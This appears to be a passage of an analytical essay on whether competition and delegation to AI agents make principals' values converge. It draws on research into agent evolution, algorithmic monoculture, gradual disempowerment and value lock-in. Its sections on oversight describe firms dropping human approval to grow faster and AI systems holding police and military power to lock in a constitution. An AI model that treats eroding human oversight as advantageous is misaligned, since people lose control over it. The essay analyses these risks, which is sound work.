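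Copying a whole agent can also bring unwanted traits. In the market with token charges, accuracy collapsed even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. A charity that copies a rival's agent because it is cheap might pick up habits it never thought to forbid.

The comparison group's answers also became longer and more accurate, although the changes were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. If the trend is real, the model that rewrote the prompts was pushing every population in the same direction, even without competition.

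*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to modelling principals. Its simulated users start with different preferences about which model to use and what general attitude to give it. Less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones, and they can copy the attitude as well as the model. A charity that told its agents to be ruthless because ruthless agents prosper would keep its purpose but lose some of its scruples.

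Tournaments between AI models give some reason to expect that delegation makes competitors more alike. In *CoopEval* (2026), the more cooperative models died out under the replicator equation, which makes successful models more common, and everyone's payoff fell. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the same equation to agents with three different objectives. In one game, one type increased its share from almost every starting mixture.

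Trials with money have not produced such a clear winner. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test on stock and cryptocurrency markets, AI agents often beat buying and holding, but no model or agent did best across all assets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money. Equal capital makes their growth rates easy to compare, but one model would come first even if all six were equally skilled, so a single contest can't show which strategy is best.

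### What human oversight costs

Competition may also push principals towards the same way of making decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. Firms can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Once firms expect to automate a job, they stop training people for it, which makes automation more likely.

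Suppose the dynasty lets AI agents run its businesses and grows at 20% a year. The charity's trustees want to approve every investment, and the delay holds its growth to 5%. If the two start equal, the charity holds about 21% of their combined resources after ten years and 6% after 20. These growth rates are invented, but they show how little time the trustees would have to respond if the gap in growth rates were large.

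If AI agents did exactly what the trustees want, this problem would be easy to solve. The trustees' approval would add nothing, so the charity could delegate every decision and keep its values. The problem would remain for a principal that values human decision-making as an end in itself. As with a rule against causing suffering, the principal may be unable to wait until it has grown to act on that value, because growth itself requires violating it.

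Kulveit and colleagues think faithful agents are not enough, since the economy and the state serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI replaces most workers, people who own no capital lose the income that gives them influence. In Becker's model, impatient households spent their savings but could still live on their wages; without wages, they would have nothing to compete with.

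A similar change could affect what states want. Governments have depended on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, so they have had a reason to educate and represent them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to do either. Its agents might carry out its goals perfectly while those goals moved closer to the goals of whoever owns the AI.

This seems to me the most plausible route from delegation to similar values, but nobody has measured how strong it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people could still catch its costly mistakes, human oversight would save firms more money than it cost. Governments could also require every firm to keep human approval, so that keeping it put no firm at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt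 that such a rule would last, since companies that profit from automation would use their money to influence law and public opinion.

### When everyone hires the same adviser

Principals can also become alike because they buy the same product. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

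Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Let the firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the standard models of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, the firm's average gain is:

| | Rival makes its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
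| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they end up with 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have had if neither had. The firm that hires second gets the second name on the list they share, whereas its own ranking would have given it an independent chance to correct a mistake in that list.

The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. The more important result for convergence is that the firms became alike although neither outgrew nor imitated the other.

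Using AI from different suppliers might not make competitors' decisions much less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one set of tests, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Competitors that independently choose the best model may therefore make the same mistakes.

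The evidence on open-ended questions is less clear. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each. The similarity between different models' answers averaged 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions usually score 0.1 to 0.2. Two models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

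Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated questions are the wrong comparison. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some similarity remains to be explained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 newer models, compared it to a river. The models gave more varied answers when the prompt asked for variety. The original study had no human answers to compare with, so we don't know whether people would have been much more original.

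Similar wording doesn't imply similar ideas, either. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike in its wording, but he found no evidence that the approaches did. If the dynasty and the charity let the same model write their investment reports, the reports may sound alike while the investments differ.

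One model can even produce different strategies in the same market. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran all five competing firms in each of three experiments. The firms almost always invested the same amount, but they split into two groups that produced different quantities. Total output was low enough to keep average prices 12% to 32% above the level at which no firm could gain by changing only its own plans. As with hawks and doves, a firm's most profitable choice presumably depended on its rivals' choices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which two models sold two products, and each gave up the product in which its rival had lower costs.

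Competitors that delegate decisions to the same AI model tend to develop the same blind spots, but not necessarily the same strategy. The model affects their values only if they let it influence what they want.

### Rerunning societies of AI agents

Researchers can replay the evolution of AI agents more easily than that of bacteria, because they can restart a whole population in minutes. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran societies of 12 agents that all used the same model. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, an agent could give some of its units to another, which received twice the amount, and it could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The study included five runs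 of ten generations for each of three models.

The results differed by model. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, which made them richer. GPT-4o's resources declined in all five runs. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved at first and then collapsed. When the agents could also pay to punish one another, Claude's societies did somewhat better, but Gemini's did much worse because its agents punished too often.

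Runs of the same model also differed. Three of Claude's five societies learned to cooperate, and two failed. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in the societies that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in those that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society has to start above some threshold of generosity to learn to cooperate. However, even if early generosity made no difference, the three most generous societies would be the ones that succeeded one time in ten by chance.

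The samples are smaller than they look. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) found that after 30 rounds of social interaction, identical copies of a model gave different answers to a personality questionnaire on topics they hadn't discussed. The study concludes that each interacting population should count as one observation. By that standard, Vallinder and Hughes have five observations per model, not 60. Vallinder and Hughes also couldn't rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies to be more or less generous, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues added their group with random replacement.

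Later work also finds differences between models. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), models cooperated at markedly different levels under identical incentives and networks, though their behaviour varied less than human participants' did. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that agents built on Google's Gemini were quicker to retaliate and to exploit others, while OpenAI's were more forgiving. These differences may not last, since *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reports that most model families are moving towards the same rule for judging whether others have behaved well.

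*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes many runs of one simulated world from the same start, in which the agents chose whom to talk to. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' individual sociability could explain.

Other results depended heavily on early luck. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market of AI companies 50 times, with ten different histories of early accidents. The same company led at the end of 37 runs, but its final market share ranged from 7% to 81%. In the five runs where it had a critical incident in round 7, before it had built a large share, it ended with 7% to 44%. In the eight runs where its first critical incident came in round 20 or later, it ended with 32% to 73%. Later accidents did less harm, which fits Desjardins's account of path dependence,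 where the order of events can matter. Ten histories are too few to show how often this happens.

These results are hard to apply to principals. The agents played simple games for at most a few dozen rounds, and several of the models are now years out of date. Most differences between the societies came from the choice of model, which a principal can change in a day, while the principal's purpose may stay the same for generations. None of the experiments had principals with lasting purposes competing for resources through their agents. The experiments do show that agents that start out identical and face identical rules can still reach different outcomes, so delegating to the same AI would not by itself make history turn out the same way if it were rerun.

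### Goals that no longer change

Principals would be more likely to stay different if AI let them protect their goals. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The paper, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) quotes, defines global value lock-in by applying this to the values of all powerful actors.

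Arthur's competing technologies illustrate the definition. Technology A's chance of winning is 73% when it leads by five users, 95% when it leads by ten, and 100% once it leads by 11. The uncertainty shrinks as the lead grows, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, as the philosopher William MacAskill also points out in the Forethought essay.

Lock-in does not have to make competitors alike. A dictator could lock in one set of values everywhere, while a stable balance of power could lock in several. MacAskill describes ways in which advanced AI could remove the things that have kept values changing until now:

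| Why values change today | What could stop the change |
|---|---|
| Later officials reinterpret an institution's rules | An AI system that enforces the original rules |
| Leaders and founders die | Very long lives, or digital copies of people |
| Children differ from their parents | Successors designed to have particular preferences |
| People change their minds | Technology for fixing one's own beliefs |

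The AI-enforced institution is the most developed of these. A government would train an AI system to understand its constitution and want to enforce it, then give it power over the police and the army. The government would store copies in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. Working copies might change as they learned, and the personality experiment showed that identical copies can grow apart through their interactions. The government would therefore regularly reload the original and ask it whether the working copies still followed the constitution. Two countries could use the same method to bind each other to a treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems wanted.

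Reliable copying protects a goal because selection needs variation. Suppose the charity divides its money equally among 1,000 funds, each run by a copy of the same agent. Each fund spends some of its returns on bed nets and grows at 4% a year. If one copy loses the instruction to buy nets and its fund grows at 5%, that fund will hold half of the charity's money after about 720 years. If every copy keeps the instruction, all the funds keep buying nets and growing at 4%. In Price's equation, the covariance term is then zero because the funds don't differ, and the transmission term is zero because none of them changes.

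But exact copying does not protect the charity against a dynasty that grows faster. To keep its share, the charity would still have to postpone its spending, or live in a world where resources are much easier to defend than to take. MacAskill notes that periods when defence had this advantage have always ended so far, because somebody invented a better way to attack. He expects this to stop if there is eventually nothing important left to invent. Whoever held territory then could keep it without having to grow as fast as their neighbours.

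A principal might not need any of this technology at first. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Its success depends on whether the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, its chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%. If the risk halves each time, its chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

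MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century. His argument assumes that AI will soon be able to do most of what people can do and will speed up other technology enormously. The experiments with present-day agents don't test that assumption.

### Would long reflection bring values together?

Principals who can fix their goals might first want to think carefully about which goals to fix. If better reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions, their values would then converge even without competition. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that values would converge this way in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

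They accept that people already agree on a good deal, such as the value of health and wealth, but health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Agreement may break down once technology can give people nearly everything they need. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure diseases first. Later, the first might want to fill the world with minds in constant bliss, and the second might find that horrible.

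People may also agree now because they have thought so little. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions, and who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. If each step of reflection were in a random direction, two people would typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps and about 141 apart after 10,000.

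If there are right answers in ethics that anyone can discover by reasoning, reflection could be less like a random walk and more like Beatty's marble, which rolls to the bottom of the bowl from wherever it starts. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely in that case, but they think the correct view might strike most people as alien, so people could learn it and still not act on it. If there are no such answers, they see little reason for different starting points to lead to the same place. Even two people who want to maximize happiness would have to agree on what counts as happiness and which experiences contain the most of it.

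Better advisers would help with disagreements that come from factual mistakes or bad logic. But people also choose how to reflect. The head of the dynasty might ask his AI adviser how best to preserve the family without ever asking whether it is worth preserving, and a faithful agent would answer the question he asked.

This argument depends on how similar AI models are. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would push their conclusions further apart. But if most people consulted a few models with similar habits, their values might converge because of those habits, whether or not their conclusions were right.

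Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss the convergence in values that Kremer and colleagues found in surveys. Liberal values may have spread because particular countries industrialized first and won particular wars. They may also suit economies that depend on educated workers, or trade and the fear of war may reward countries for fitting in. None of these explanations implies that the trend will continue once AI does most of the work.

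Selection for patience would not bring values together either, since fanatics can be as patient as altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that patient actors may not have time to come out ahead if the most important decisions come soon and then persist. In the example of 5% and 4% growth, lock-in after a century would leave the slower principal with a permanent 28% share.
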